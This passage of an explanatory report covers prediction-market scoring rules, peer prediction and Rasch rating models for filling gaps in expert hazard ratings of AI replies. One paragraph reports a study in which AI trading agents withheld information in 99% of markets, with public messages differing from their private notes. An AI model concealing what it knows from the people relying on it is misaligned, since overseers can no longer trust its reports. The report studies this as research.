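p_i = e^(q_i/b) / Σ e^(q_k/b),

where the sum runs over all states. Each purchase raises the price of one state and lowers the others, and the prices always add up to $1. To find the cost of a larger purchase, the program calculates b ln(Σ e^(q_k/b)) before and after it and charges the difference.

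The number b is the liquidity parameter, which determines how much money it takes to move a price. Suppose b is $100 and a judge wants to raise a yes/no question from 50% to 80%. The judge has to buy about 139 "yes" contracts, which cost $92, or 66 cents each on average. The judge gains $47 if the answer is yes and loses $92 if it is no, the same as under the scoring rule. If b were $10, the judge would need a tenth as many contracts and would gain or lose a tenth as much.

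A large b gives specialists more reason to research a question, but costs the sponsor more and requires larger deposits. With a small b, a careless bet of a few dollars can swing the price. Theory gives little guidance on how to set b, a choice Devanur, Dudík and colleagues call "more (black) art than science" in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015).

### A bet on a link between two questions

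Let B be the claim that an AI system will troubleshoot a virus culture for a self-described technician, and A the claim that it will do so for a self-described student. The market starts with all four states at 25%. A specialist has no opinion on whether the system will help the technician, but thinks that if it does, it will probably help the student too. The specialist therefore raises P(A given B), the probability of A if B is true, from 50% to 80%.

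| State | Before | After | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% | 40% | +0.47b |
| B without A | 25% | 10% | −0.92b |
| A without B | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Neither | 25% | 25% | 0 |

If the system helps the technician, the specialist's payoff is either b ln(0.40/0.25), a gain of about 0.47b, or b ln(0.10/0.25), a loss of about 0.92b. If the system refuses, the specialist neither gains nor loses. If the specialist's 80% is right and B has a 50% chance, the expected profit is about 0.10b.

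P(B) is still 50%, but P(A) has risen from 50% to 65%. The program calculated the new P(A) from the link and the current P(B), without an estimate of P(A) from the specialist.

Later bets on B also change P(A) through the same link. If a judge who knows how the system treats technicians raises P(B) to 90%, P(A) rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. Two judges have now given the student question a probability, although neither answered it. This helps fill in a table that has more cells than answers.

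However, the 77% is only partly expert judgment. The last 0.5 in the calculation, the chance that the system helps the student if it refuses the technician, is still the market's starting value. A mistaken link would also change other estimates just as easily as a correct one, and with only six specialists, nobody may notice the mistake.

### Why the bet leaves P(B) unchanged

The specialist took no risk on B, so the bet contains no information about B, and P(B) should not move. The logarithmic rule guarantees this because the payoff in each state is b times the logarithm of the ratio of that state's new probability to its old one. The payoff is zero in both states where B is false, so their probabilities must stay the same. Their sum is the probability that B is false, so P(B) stays the same too.

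Under other scoring rules, the payoff in one state also depends on the probabilities of the other states. The quadratic rule, for example, includes the sum of the squared probabilities of all states. If a specialist makes a bet that raises P(A given B) to 80% and pays nothing unless B happens, the probabilities of the two states without B must rise to offset the change in that sum. In the example, P(B) falls from 50% to about 46%, although nobody has bet against B. Hanson proved that with three or more states, only the logarithmic rule avoids such side effects.

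The logarithmic rule also preserves certain independence relations. Hanson's example is a market on whether it will rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Suppose that once Tuesday's weather is known, Monday's adds nothing to the forecast for Wednesday. A bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday preserves this independence and leaves the probability of rain on Monday unchanged. It may also change the probability of rain on Wednesday, but only by changing Tuesday's. Hanson calls this modularity. It lets specialists bet on the links they know about without disturbing unrelated parts of the network.

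Even with modularity, a bet can change probabilities that a specialist accepts, so specialists have to choose their bets carefully. Suppose another specialist thinks 65% is too high for A and moves it directly back to 50%. The program then scales down the probabilities of both states with A and scales up the other two, which lowers P(B) to 45% and P(A given B) to 68%. If this specialist accepts the earlier values of P(B) and P(A given B) and objects only because they think the system would rarely help a student without helping a technician, the better bet is on A given not B. Lowering that from 50% to 20% also brings P(A) to 50%, without changing P(B) or P(A given B).

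### What the subsidy costs

The sponsor pays most when the last report gives 100% to the true state. If that state started at probability p_i, the payment is b ln(1/p_i). Averaged over all states, using the starting probabilities as weights, this is

b × (−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The part in brackets is the entropy of the starting distribution, which measures how uncertain it is. The sponsor in effect pays to remove that uncertainty.

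For one yes/no question that starts at 50%, the entropy is ln 2, so the sponsor can lose at most 0.69b. With two separate markets of this kind, the sponsor can lose up to 1.39b. A joint market over both questions has four states, each starting at 25%, and the sponsor's maximum loss is b ln 4, which is also 1.39b. The joint market accepts bets on every combination of the two questions for the same maximum subsidy. For 240 yes/no cells, the limit is 240 × 0.69b, or about 166b, which is roughly $1,660 if b is $10.

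If the sponsor already believes that the questions are linked, the joint market is cheaper. The entropy of a joint distribution is never greater than the sum of the entropies of its parts, and is smaller if the parts depend on each other. Suppose the two questions start with a 40% chance that both are true, 40% that neither is, and 10% for each of the other states. Each question still has a probability of 50%, but the joint entropy is 1.19 instead of the 1.39 it would be if the questions were independent. The sponsor has less to pay for because learning the answer to one question gives some information about the other.

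The comparison assumes the same b in both cases. Also, when the starting probabilities are unequal, the entropy limits only the loss the sponsor expects based on its own beliefs. If a state that started at 10% turns out to be true, the sponsor may have to pay 2.3b.

Opening a separate market for every combination is far more expensive, because the sponsor pays for the same information in each market that contains it. Ten yes/no questions have 1,023 combinations of one or more questions. If all outcomes start at equal probabilities, separate markets could lose 512 times as much as one joint market. Moshrefi and colleagues replayed trades from 83 basketball games and found that separate logarithmic markets would have lost $174,050 in total, while a design in which the markets share information would have earned $31. Although a joint market loses less money, computing prices over so many states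 can be prohibitively slow.

### Traders with small budgets

The guarantee of honest reporting depends on judges being able to afford the deposit. The specialist who raised P(A given B) to 80% needed a deposit of 0.92b. On a single yes/no question, a judge with less money stops early but still moves the price toward what they believe. With 0.4b, someone who believes 80% can raise the price from 50% to about 66%.

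With three or more possible outcomes, a price can move the wrong way. Suppose outcomes X, Y and Z start at one-third each, and a judge has a budget of 0.51b:

| | Starting price | Judge's belief | Price after the judge's best trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 33% | 55% | 49% |
| Y | 33% | 35% | 31% |
| Z | 33% | 10% | 20% |

The judge thinks Y is slightly underpriced, but the trade lowers its price. Lowering Z to 20% uses up the whole budget, because the judge would lose 0.51b if Z happened. That leaves 80% for X and Y together, although the judge would give them 90%. Splitting that 80% in proportion to the judge's beliefs, 55 to 35, is the most profitable choice and puts Y at 31%.

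Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, proved that no smooth scoring rule avoids this problem, under mild technical conditions. Restricting the market to two yes/no questions that everyone considers independent doesn't help. They also showed that judges with different beliefs can make the same report. With the budget above, someone who believes 80%, 15% and 5% and someone who believes 90%, 5% and 5% would both move the prices to 60%, 20% and 20%. Later traders can't tell which of the two beliefs led to those prices, even if they know the budget.

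More traders with the same belief would help. Devanur and colleagues showed that under the logarithmic rule, with one contract for every state, these traders' budgets add up. If a second judge with the same belief and budget traded after the one in the table, Y would rise to 34%. But an assessment with one or two specialists per area might not have a second judge.

In Fortnow and Sami's solution, each judge states a full belief and makes a deposit, and the market moves only part of the way towards that belief. A judge who deposits half of the largest amount that any change could require moves the market half the way and gets half the usual payment. The market always moves straight towards the judge's belief, but less far than the deposit could have taken it under the ordinary rule, because the judge never risks the full deposit. For a small panel, the sponsor could also give each specialist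 enough money to bet with, at some extra expense.

### Traders who wait

Honest reporting is also sure to be a judge's best strategy only if the judge ignores their own later bets. A judge who can bet more than once might withhold information, or bet the wrong way to mislead others and profit from their mistakes. Whether this is profitable depends on how the judges' information is related.

Take two cases. In one, two specialists test separately whether an AI system can do a task. The market starts at 50%, and each test gives the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. In the other, the question is whether the system can complete both steps of a process. A chemist knows whether it can do one step, and a physician knows whether it can do the other. Each step has an independent 50% chance, so the market starts at 25%. If everyone bets honestly and understands the other's bet,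 their average profits are:

| | Betting first | Betting second |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same task | 0.19b | 0.13b |
| One step each | 0.22b | 0.35b |

Two tests of the same task partly overlap, so whoever bets second has less to add. If the chemist and the physician each cover one step instead, good news from the chemist raises the probability only to 50%, and the physician can then settle the question, so both would rather bet second.

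Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, proved general versions of both results for the logarithmic rule. If the judges' information is independent once the true answer is given, as with the two tests, the only equilibrium is for everyone to bet honestly as soon as they can. If the pieces of information are independent of each other and together determine the answer, as with the two steps, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, showed that in this second case, if the market has a fixed number of turns, each judge waits until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has taken it. They compare this kind of information to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, which is much like what specialists have when each understands one part of a question.

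The judges still reveal everything by their last turn, which limits the damage from the delay. But an observer learns little from the prices until then, and a specialist who drops out early leaves without revealing what they know. The theory also assumes that traders can work out what others know from how they bet. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this with groups of three AI agents that traded under a logarithmic rule. In theory, the price should have approached the truth in all four puzzles. The median market gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 100% in the two easiest puzzles, 73% in the third and 50% in the hardest, no better than a guess. More capable models did better on the first three puzzles but not on the hardest.

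Galanis also reports that agents withheld information in 99% of the markets, based on public messages that were shorter than the agents' private notes and differed from them in content. These differences don't necessarily mean that the agents concealed information deliberately. Instructing the agents to plan for later rounds did not significantly change the accuracy of the prices.

To discourage waiting, Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payments over time. The price then approaches the fully informed price at an exponential rate. With a small panel, the organisers can instead give each judge a single turn. Nobody can then profit from misleading later traders, so judges again do best by betting honestly. But a specialist who has already had a turn can't respond to a colleague's surprising bet.

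## Combinatorial markets in computation and in practice

A market maker that stores a probability for every state soon runs out of memory. In the example, the 30 cells of a single hazard area have about 1.07 billion states. At eight bytes per probability, that takes 8.6 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can store. Each further question doubles the amount, so 40 questions take 8.8 terabytes, and no computer could store the states of all 240 cells. Hanson (2008), in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, considers such a market easy to build for up to millions of numbers, enough for a little over 20 yes/no questions.

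### Why exact prices are hard to compute

The program could instead keep a list of past bets and work out a price only when somebody asks for one. This saves memory but not time. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) proved that computing exact prices under the logarithmic rule is #P-hard, even if people may bet only on two events at a time, such as "A or B". Nobody knows a fast method for #P-hard problems, which are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, such as colouring a map with three colours.

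The proof shows how to count with a market maker's prices. Suppose there are three events, A, B and C, and each of the eight states starts with a weight of 1. A trader buys b ln 8 contracts on "A or B" and the same number on "not A, or C". Each purchase multiplies by 8 the weight of every state in which the contract pays. Both contracts pay in four states, which now have a weight of 64 each, and only one pays in each of the other four, which have a weight of 8 each. The weights add up to 288. Dividing by 64 and rounding down gives 4, the number of states in which both contracts pay.

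The bill is b ln(288/8), and the trader can work out the total from it. With many events and contracts, the same method would count the solutions to a kind of logic puzzle for which counting is #P-hard. A program that always computed the bill quickly would therefore solve these counting problems quickly.

Bets on rankings are just as hard, whether the bet is that one competitor finishes third or that one beats another. For bets on finishing positions, Chen and colleagues offer an approximation that needs only a table of competitors and positions. With 20 competitors, the table has 400 entries, while there are about 2.4 quintillion possible rankings.

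These results concern the worst case, but some markets have enough structure to be priced exactly, such as those where people bet on how far each team will get in a knockout tournament.

### Bets within a Bayesian network

One remedy is to restrict the market to distributions that a Bayesian network can describe. Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, group the variables into overlapping clusters, called cliques, and store one table per clique. Suppose A is linked to B and B to C, but A tells us nothing more about C once B is known. Two tables are then enough, because

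P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B).

When a bet on A changes the first table, the program passes the new probability of B to the second table and updates the probability of C.

Prices are exact as long as each bet concerns variables in the same clique. A bet on A given C would create a direct link between them, which the network lacks. The program can refuse the bet or use the closest distribution that fits the network, which gives the trader a slightly different change from the one they wanted. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, suggest instead translating the distant condition into conditions within the clique and letting the trader bet on those.

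The size of the largest clique matters much more than the number of variables. A clique of 11 yes/no variables has 2,048 entries, and one of 21 has about 2.1 million. Sun and colleagues tested random networks of 30 to 960 variables and found that the program easily handled cliques of 11 but slowed noticeably at 21. Earlier programs, which listed every state, could handle only about 20 related variables.

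The method also lets traders reuse their deposits. Someone with one contract that pays $10 if A happens and another that pays $10 if it doesn't is certain to receive $10, so the program lets them bet with that money now. It does this for complicated sets of bets by finding the outcome that would leave the trader with the least money. This would help specialists with small budgets, who might otherwise have to stop after a few bets.

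Whether the 240 cells would fit into such a network depends on how they are linked. If they form a chain, no clique needs more than two cells. If each cell is linked to its neighbours along all three dimensions of the table, a straightforward grouping needs cliques of 31 cells, with more than two billion entries each. The organisers would then have to leave out many links, which specialists could bet on only approximately or not at all.

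### Simple markets joined by constraints

The other remedy is to run many small markets and correct the contradictions between them. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes a market with a separate logarithmic market maker for each single question and for each combination that traders ask about. The market's software also keeps a list of rules that coherent prices must obey, such as that the price of A must equal the price of "A and B" plus the price of "A without B".

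When prices break a rule, someone can make a certain profit by buying a claim where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which is called arbitrage. The program does this itself. Suppose A starts at 50% in its own market, and each of the four combinations of A and B starts at 25% in a second market. If a trader raises A to 70% in the first market, the program sells A there and buys both combinations that include A in the second market until the two markets agree. If both markets have the same liquidity, b, they agree at about 60%, and the program makes a certain profit of 0.04b.

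The trader's bet has moved A by 10 percentage points instead of 20, whereas in a single joint market A would have stayed at 70%. Separate markets can also need a larger subsidy. If all outcomes start equally likely, two single markets and a market on the pair can lose up to 2.77b in total, twice the limit for one joint market, although arbitrage profits may offset part of any loss.

This design allows bets that a sparse Bayesian network would not, but its prices are not always coherent. Checking every rule would bring back the original computing problem, so the program enforces some rules and searches for violations of certain others. Contradictions involving many markets can remain.

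An ordinary exchange leaves arbitrage to traders, who may not find it profitable to correct small contradictions between prices. A trader who sells "A and B" and buys A loses half the gap between the buying and selling prices on each, or 8.5 cents in total at the average gaps that Rana and colleagues found on Kalshi. At those gaps, the trade guarantees a profit only if the midpoint price of "A and B" is more than 8.5 cents above that of A.

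### Laboratory tests with few traders

The early experiments came out of the Policy Analysis Market, a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for betting on political and military events in the Middle East. In *The Policy Analysis Market*, Polk, Hanson and colleagues assumed that each trader would understand only a small part of the field, such as how a war in Iraq might affect Jordan. They expected trading to be thin even with 10,000 traders. DARPA shut the project down in 2003, before trading began.

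*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) compared several ways of pooling such partial knowledge. One setting had three people and three yes/no variables, and the other had six people and eight variables, which makes 256 states. Ledyard's chapter *Designing Information Markets for Policy Analysis* describes the procedure. The experimenters chose one of several urns at random and drew ten balls from it, each marked with a value for every variable. In the smaller setting, one person saw the values of A and B, another saw B and C, and the third saw A and C. The participants, Caltech students, had twelve minutes to estimate the probabilities of all the states.

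Because the experimenters knew all ten draws, they could calculate the best possible estimate and measure how far each method fell short of it:

- Individuals reported their own estimates under a scoring rule. In the smaller setting, two-thirds did better than someone who knew the rules but had seen no draws. In the larger setting, they generally did worse than that.
- Ordinary markets, one per variable, mostly did worse than the individuals. There was very little trading.
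- In a call market, the organisers collected bids, including conditional ones, and matched them all at once. This improved on the individuals in the smaller setting but not in the larger one.
- Hanson's market scoring rule did best, with some improvement in the smaller setting and a significant one in the larger.

Even the market scoring rule left most of the information unused. Its estimates were generally worse than those a single perfectly rational participant could have calculated from their own share of the draws. The chapter's graphs include only 8 trials of the market scoring rule in the smaller setting and 17 in the larger. Still, this experiment most closely resembles a panel of specialists, because the participants' knowledge only partly overlapped.

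Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, tested whether a small group needs a market at all. Groups of three students saw tosses of coins with unknown biases and had to estimate the chances of the next result. The simple setting had two possible results and the complex one had eight. The researchers compared four methods:

- a double auction, in which people trade with each other as on an ordinary exchange
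- pari-mutuel betting, as at a racetrack, where winners share the pool
- Hanson's market scoring rule
- an iterated poll, in which everyone states probabilities, sees the group's average and answers again, five times in all

The poll resembled the Delphi method, but it paid everyone according to the accuracy of the final average. The table shows the average distance from the best possible estimate, so lower is better. Each figure covers 32 rounds.

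| | Two results | Eight results |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Pari-mutuel betting | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

With eight results, the poll was clearly better than the double auction, which is also the main finding of the published version, *Prediction Markets* (2010). The poll's lead over the market scoring rule could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

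Healy and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poll's success. Everyone in a group earned the same amount from the poll, so nobody gained by misleading the others. Averaging also limited the damage from one bad answer, whereas under the market scoring rule the last person to report can spoil the result. In the double auction, people concentrated on a few of the eight contracts, and they mispriced two outcomes whose probabilities anyone could have calculated without seeing any tosses.

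Everyone in this experiment saw tosses of all the coins, so the participants had different samples of the same evidence, whereas a panel of specialists would have different expertise. Averaging suits people with similar evidence, but it works less well when one person knows the answer and two are guessing. The poll also did poorly in absolute terms. With eight results, it beat an estimate based only on the rules of the experiment in 31% of rounds, compared with 25% for the market scoring rule and none for the double auction.

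Ordinary markets have also had mixed results in other experiments. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists several experiments that used variants of a classic design and found substantial mispricing.

### Markets with hundreds or thousands of users

In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report a larger test of market designs, from a forecasting tournament on world events. They randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to a double auction or to a market with a logarithmic market maker, both covering the same 147 questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average Brier penalty was 0.211 for the market maker and 0.245 for the double auction.

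In theory, a market maker should help most where few people trade, and the double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. But traders chose which questions to trade on, and the correlation between the number of traders and the market maker's advantage was weak (absolute value 0.17). The median question had more than 70 traders in each market, so the experiment provides little evidence about panels of six.

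In the tournament's next season, Atanasov and colleagues compared the market maker with polls in which teams discussed the questions. They also compared forecasters from the top 2% of earlier seasons with everyone else:

| Average Brier penalty | Top forecasters | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Team polls | 0.156 | 0.203 |

The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant, but the difference between the groups of forecasters was, although the top groups were only about a third as large. A plain average of two teams of top forecasters, 24 to 28 people, also beat a plain average of more than 300 others. Organisers with a small budget may therefore gain more by looking for good judges than by building a market, but some areas have only one or two competent specialists to choose from.

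Dudík and colleagues ran a combinatorial market on the 2012 US election, in which users could construct millions of different bets, such as that one party would win both Ohio and Pennsylvania. In seven weeks, 437 people made 3,137 trades with play money. About a third of the users bet on at least one combination, and about one in six trades was on a combination. People bought 514 different contracts, and 261 of these had only one buyer, for whom an ordinary exchange would have struggled to find a seller.

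The market usually forecast presidential races in individual states more accurately than PredictWise, a service that combined polls and betting markets, but it was slightly less accurate on Senate races. The market's advantage was larger for pairs of states. PredictWise did not forecast pairs, so the researchers derived its figures with simple rules, such as treating the states as independent.

Traders deserve only part of the credit, because the organisers' starting prices for the presidential races were already very accurate. The organisers also had to guess how closely states were linked. If two states had a 40% and a 50% chance of voting Republican, the starting price for both doing so could be anywhere from 20%, if independent, to 40%, if as closely linked as possible. The 240 cells form 28,680 pairs, and six specialists would leave nearly all of them at the organisers' starting prices.

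Dudík and colleagues replayed the trades with and without the constraints linking the markets to see whether the links helped. The constraints improved the logarithmic score for every group of questions. They improved the quadratic score only for the Senate, House and governor races, and separate markets did slightly better on that score for presidential questions. The researchers assumed that people would have placed the same orders at different prices, and had to guess the highest price each person would have paid.

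The replay also showed that the results depended heavily on the liquidity parameter b. The organisers found out only after the election that the best value was about 3,000 for presidential questions and about 20 for the other races, where there was less trading.

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded two longer-running markets that used Bayesian networks. DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and covered foreign events, with about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. Hanson and colleagues report that it accepted only bets within a clique. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that the market had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions but only about 200 forecasts a day, or one per question every four days. Small cash payments for activity caused large spikes in forecasting,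 while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

AI traders could increase activity by betting on thousands of questions that people ignore. But more bets don't help if the traders lack the relevant knowledge, and the AI agents in Galanis's experiment sometimes failed to combine that knowledge even when they collectively had it.

### Questions that never resolve

All these markets could pay out because somebody eventually drew the balls, tossed the coins or counted the votes. But in most of the 240 cells, no event will ever show whether a reply would have helped someone who meant harm.

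The organisers could choose some cells at random, have them reviewed thoroughly and cancel all other bets. Honest betting would still be best for a trader who cares only about the expected payment, because nobody knows in advance which cells will be reviewed. But bets on links would rarely pay. If each cell has an independent 10% chance of review, both cells in a link have a 1% chance of being reviewed. The specialist in the earlier example expected a profit of 0.10b from a bet on the link between the student and the technician. With random reviews, the expected profit falls to 0.001b, or one cent if b is $10.

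Reviewing linked cells together would raise the payment. Finding reviewers who know more than the traders is a harder problem, because in a small field the two groups may be the same people.

A market can also change the outcome it is meant to predict. Ledyard's chapter gives the example of a software company whose employees bet on a release date. When the price shows a 75% chance of a late release, the managers find the faulty component and replace it. The product ships on time, and the employees who bet on a delay lose their money. Similarly, specialists who bet that an AI system will help with a virus culture would lose if the developer fixed the problem before the review. The chapter proposes conditional bets, which count only if the managers keep the component. These protect people who give warnings but require more contracts, which makes trading even thinner.

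### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays judges by comparing their reports with each other, so it needs no observed outcome. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005. Just paying two judges when they agree would not work. Suppose 10% of replies are dangerous and each judge's impression is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. A judge who finds a reply dangerous should expect the other to agree only 38% of the time, because most replies are safe, and would therefore earn more on average by reporting "safe".

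Peer prediction instead turns each report into a forecast of the other judge's report. A report of "dangerous" counts as forecasting a 38% chance that the other judge will say "dangerous", and a report of "safe" counts as forecasting a 22% chance. The organisers score the forecast with a proper scoring rule. If the other judge is honest, an honest report gives the right forecast and so the best expected score.

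The organisers need to know how common dangerous replies are and how accurate the judges are, which may be what they hoped to learn. Honesty is a stable outcome, but so is both judges always saying "safe" without reading anything. Under Brier's rule, each judge's average penalty in this example is 0.19 if both are honest and 0.05 if both always say "safe". In the second case, neither can lower their own penalty by changing strategy alone.

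Later versions address this by using many questions. For instance, the organisers can pay judges when they agree on a shared cell and deduct money when their answers to two different cells agree. Judges who always say "safe" agree in both comparisons and earn nothing. Honest judges agree on 68% of shared cells and 62% of unrelated pairs, so they earn a little.

All these versions need at least two competent judges per question, but half of the hazard areas in the example have only one. They also pay judges for predicting a colleague's answer rather than for being right. A virologist who notices a danger that the other virologist would miss can lose money by reporting it, even though such knowledge is the sort a safety assessment most needs.

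### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market is a market scoring rule that uses the last report in place of the outcome. In a design that Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, judges report in turn, and the market may end at random after any report. If the last report is q, a judge who moved the probability from p to r receives

b × [q ln(r/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

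The last few judges receive a payment that doesn't depend on this formula. A judge who moves a probability from 50% to 70% earns 0.25b if the last report is 90%, and would earn 0.34b if the event were known to have happened.

The last judge has seen all earlier reports and has some new evidence. If that judge is honest and weighs the evidence correctly, an earlier judge who puts the probability at 80% should expect the last report to be 80% on average. The expected payment for an honest report is then the same as if it depended on the real outcome.

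For this to work, the judges must share the same starting beliefs and know how strong each other's evidence can be. Suppose two judges each have evidence that is right 80% of the time, and the market starts at 50%. The first judge believes the probability is 80% and expects a payment of 0.19b for reporting this. If the first judge reports 99% instead and the second believes it, the first judge's expected payment rises to 0.62b, because the exaggeration also raises the last report. The second judge has to realise that a judge with such evidence could never honestly be 99% sure.

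The last judge must also know something about the question. In the four hazard areas with only one specialist, anyone who reported after that specialist could do little but repeat their answer. The specialist would then earn the maximum, 0.69b, by claiming to be certain, even if they weren't. In those areas, the organisers would do better to pay a fixed fee and ask for the specialist's reasons.

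## Estimating missing ratings from the pattern of known ones

Payments can improve the ratings that judges give, but they don't fill in the missing ones. A statistical model can predict those from patterns in the known ratings. For example, it can use the fact that one judge always scores lower than another, or that one way of asking makes replies more dangerous in every hazard area.

### Severe judges and poor items

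The simplest model is

rating = quality of the item − severity of the judge + noise.

Suppose judge A gives items 1 and 2 scores of 8 and 6 out of 10, and judge B gives items 3 and 4 scores of 5 and 3. B may be three points more severe than A, or B's items may be three points worse. Any mixture of the two fits equally well, because adding the same number to B's severity and to the quality of B's items leaves every rating unchanged. More ratings from A and B would not distinguish these explanations if the two judges still rated no items in common.

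One shared item would help. If B also rates item 2 and gives it a 4, B seems to be two points more severe than A, so A would probably have given items 3 and 4 scores of 7 and 5. Judges can also be linked indirectly. If B shares an item with C, and C shares one with D, all four can be compared.

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) describes how such chains arise in a clinical examination for doctors in the UK. Two examiners watch each candidate and mark independently. Examiners A to D may work together at one hospital and E to H at another, which leaves two separate groups. If E examines with A at the first hospital at the next sitting, all eight can be compared on one scale.

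Long chains are less precise than short ones because the errors add up. If the noise in a single rating has standard deviation σ, the difference between two judges estimated from ten shared items has a standard error of 0.45σ. Across a chain of four such links, the standard error is 0.89σ. For the six specialists with 240 cells, four links of ten shared cells each would use 80 of the 120 answers and reduce coverage from 120 cells to 80.

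### Many-facet Rasch models

Subtracting points works badly when judges can only say yes or no, or choose from a few categories. Educational testers use a model named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, which applies the same idea to the odds of a higher rating. A facet is anything that affects the rating, such as the item, the judge or the marking criterion. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this version to ratings of text summaries on a five-point scale:

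log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

Here P(c) is the probability of rating c, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater and δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion. The last term, τ_c, measures how hard it is to get from rating c to the next one up.

When judges answer yes or no to whether a reply is dangerous, θ is how dangerous the reply is, and a more severe judge is less likely to say yes. If only the reply and the judge affect the answer, a judge with severity −1 has an 88% chance of calling a reply with θ = 1 dangerous, and a judge with severity 1 has a 50% chance.

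McManus and colleagues fitted such a model to 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates over nine sittings. Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the variation that the model attributed to its facets, and differences in examiners' severity for 12%. Adjusting for severity would have moved 2.6% of candidates from a fail to a pass and 1.5% from a pass to a fail. The researchers suggest organisers could instead pair a severe examiner with a lenient one, so that the raw marks are fair without adjustment.

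One severity figure per judge is not always enough. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine AI models on a scale already fixed by human ratings of hateful comments. A scale built from the AI ratings alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did (a correlation of 0.92). But the AI models set a much higher bar than people did for agreeing that a comment dehumanised its target or called for violence or genocide. Subtracting a constant from every rating would not correct this, because the gap is largest for the worst content.

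They also found that raters can agree well even when the scale is faulty. On the question about violence, the AI models agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76), but the estimated thresholds between the five response options were out of order. In a working scale, each step up should be harder to reach than the one before.

A yes-or-no model also fails when all the answers are the same. If 10% of replies in an area are dangerous and a specialist judges ten replies, there is a 35% chance that none is dangerous. When that happens, the best-fitting danger level for the area is minus infinity, unless the analyst adds an assumption that rules out extreme values.

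### Connecting judges without shared items

Two judges don't always have to rate the same item. Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration*, from the manual for the Rasch program Facets, gives a plan in which 32 people each write three essays and 12 raters each mark eight. Each essay has only one rater, but all the raters are connected because each person's essays go to three different raters. The plan relies on the assumption that someone who writes one essay well tends to write the others well.

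Similarly, two virologists who judge different virus cells can be compared if the model assigns one general level of danger to the whole virus area. The assessors could then keep their 50% coverage and still estimate the difference in severity. But if one virologist happened to receive the few alarming cells, the model would partly attribute that virologist's ratings to a lenient threshold.

Even with this assumption, the four shared areas provide too few links to connect all six specialists, so the panel falls into at least two groups. Common assignment plans don't help either. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes one that lists every pair of raters and gives items to each pair in turn, but at most four of the 15 pairs of specialists here share an area.

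### Anchoring

When judges fall into separate groups, infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well, and Facets reports just one of them, according to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*. Comparisons within a group are still valid, but those between groups are meaningless without a further assumption.

Anchoring supplies this assumption by fixing some values in advance. Suppose each student does one of five tasks. An analyst who thinks the tasks are equally hard can anchor all their difficulties at zero, so that any difference in scores counts as a difference between students. If the students got their tasks at random, the analyst can instead use group anchoring, which sets the average ability of the five groups equal and attributes differences between the groups' average scores to the tasks. Experts can also pick one student from each group whom they consider equally able, and the analyst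 can anchor those students at the same value.

Linacre's *Subset reconnection* offers the same choice when judges are in separate groups. The analyst can assume either that the groups of judges are equally severe on average or that the people they judged are equally able. Suppose one group of three specialists finds 40% of replies dangerous and the other finds 20%. If the groups are equally severe, the first group's hazard areas are more dangerous, but if the hazard areas are equally dangerous, the first group is more severe. The answers already in the table give no reason to prefer either explanation.

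The assumption of equal ability is reasonable if candidates are allocated to examiners at random. McManus and colleagues cite a 1974 analysis in which examiner X passed 46.3% of 367 candidates, while 66.0% of the other candidates passed. With random allocation, this is good evidence that X was severe. But hazard areas are not allocated to specialists at random, so assuming equal danger would be hard to defend.

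It is more plausible that the two groups are equally severe on average, but with so few people this is only a rough guess. If severity varies between specialists with standard deviation s, the averages of two groups of three will typically differ by about 0.8s. With 50 specialists in each group, they would differ by about 0.2s.

*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested the method with simulations and with ratings of 75 students' musical performances by 13 raters. The method's estimates of student ability generally matched those from a fully connected design about as closely as estimates from partly connected designs did, especially with larger samples. Estimates of rater severity were less stable. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found a similar contrast when they reduced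 the number of shared items. This is mildly reassuring for assessors, who care more about the replies than about the judges, but it does not make anchoring safe where the groups really differ.

A better remedy, where possible, is for one specialist to learn enough to judge a suitable third area. Their ratings there can link two groups, so the assessors don't have to guess how the groups compare.

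### Low-rank completion

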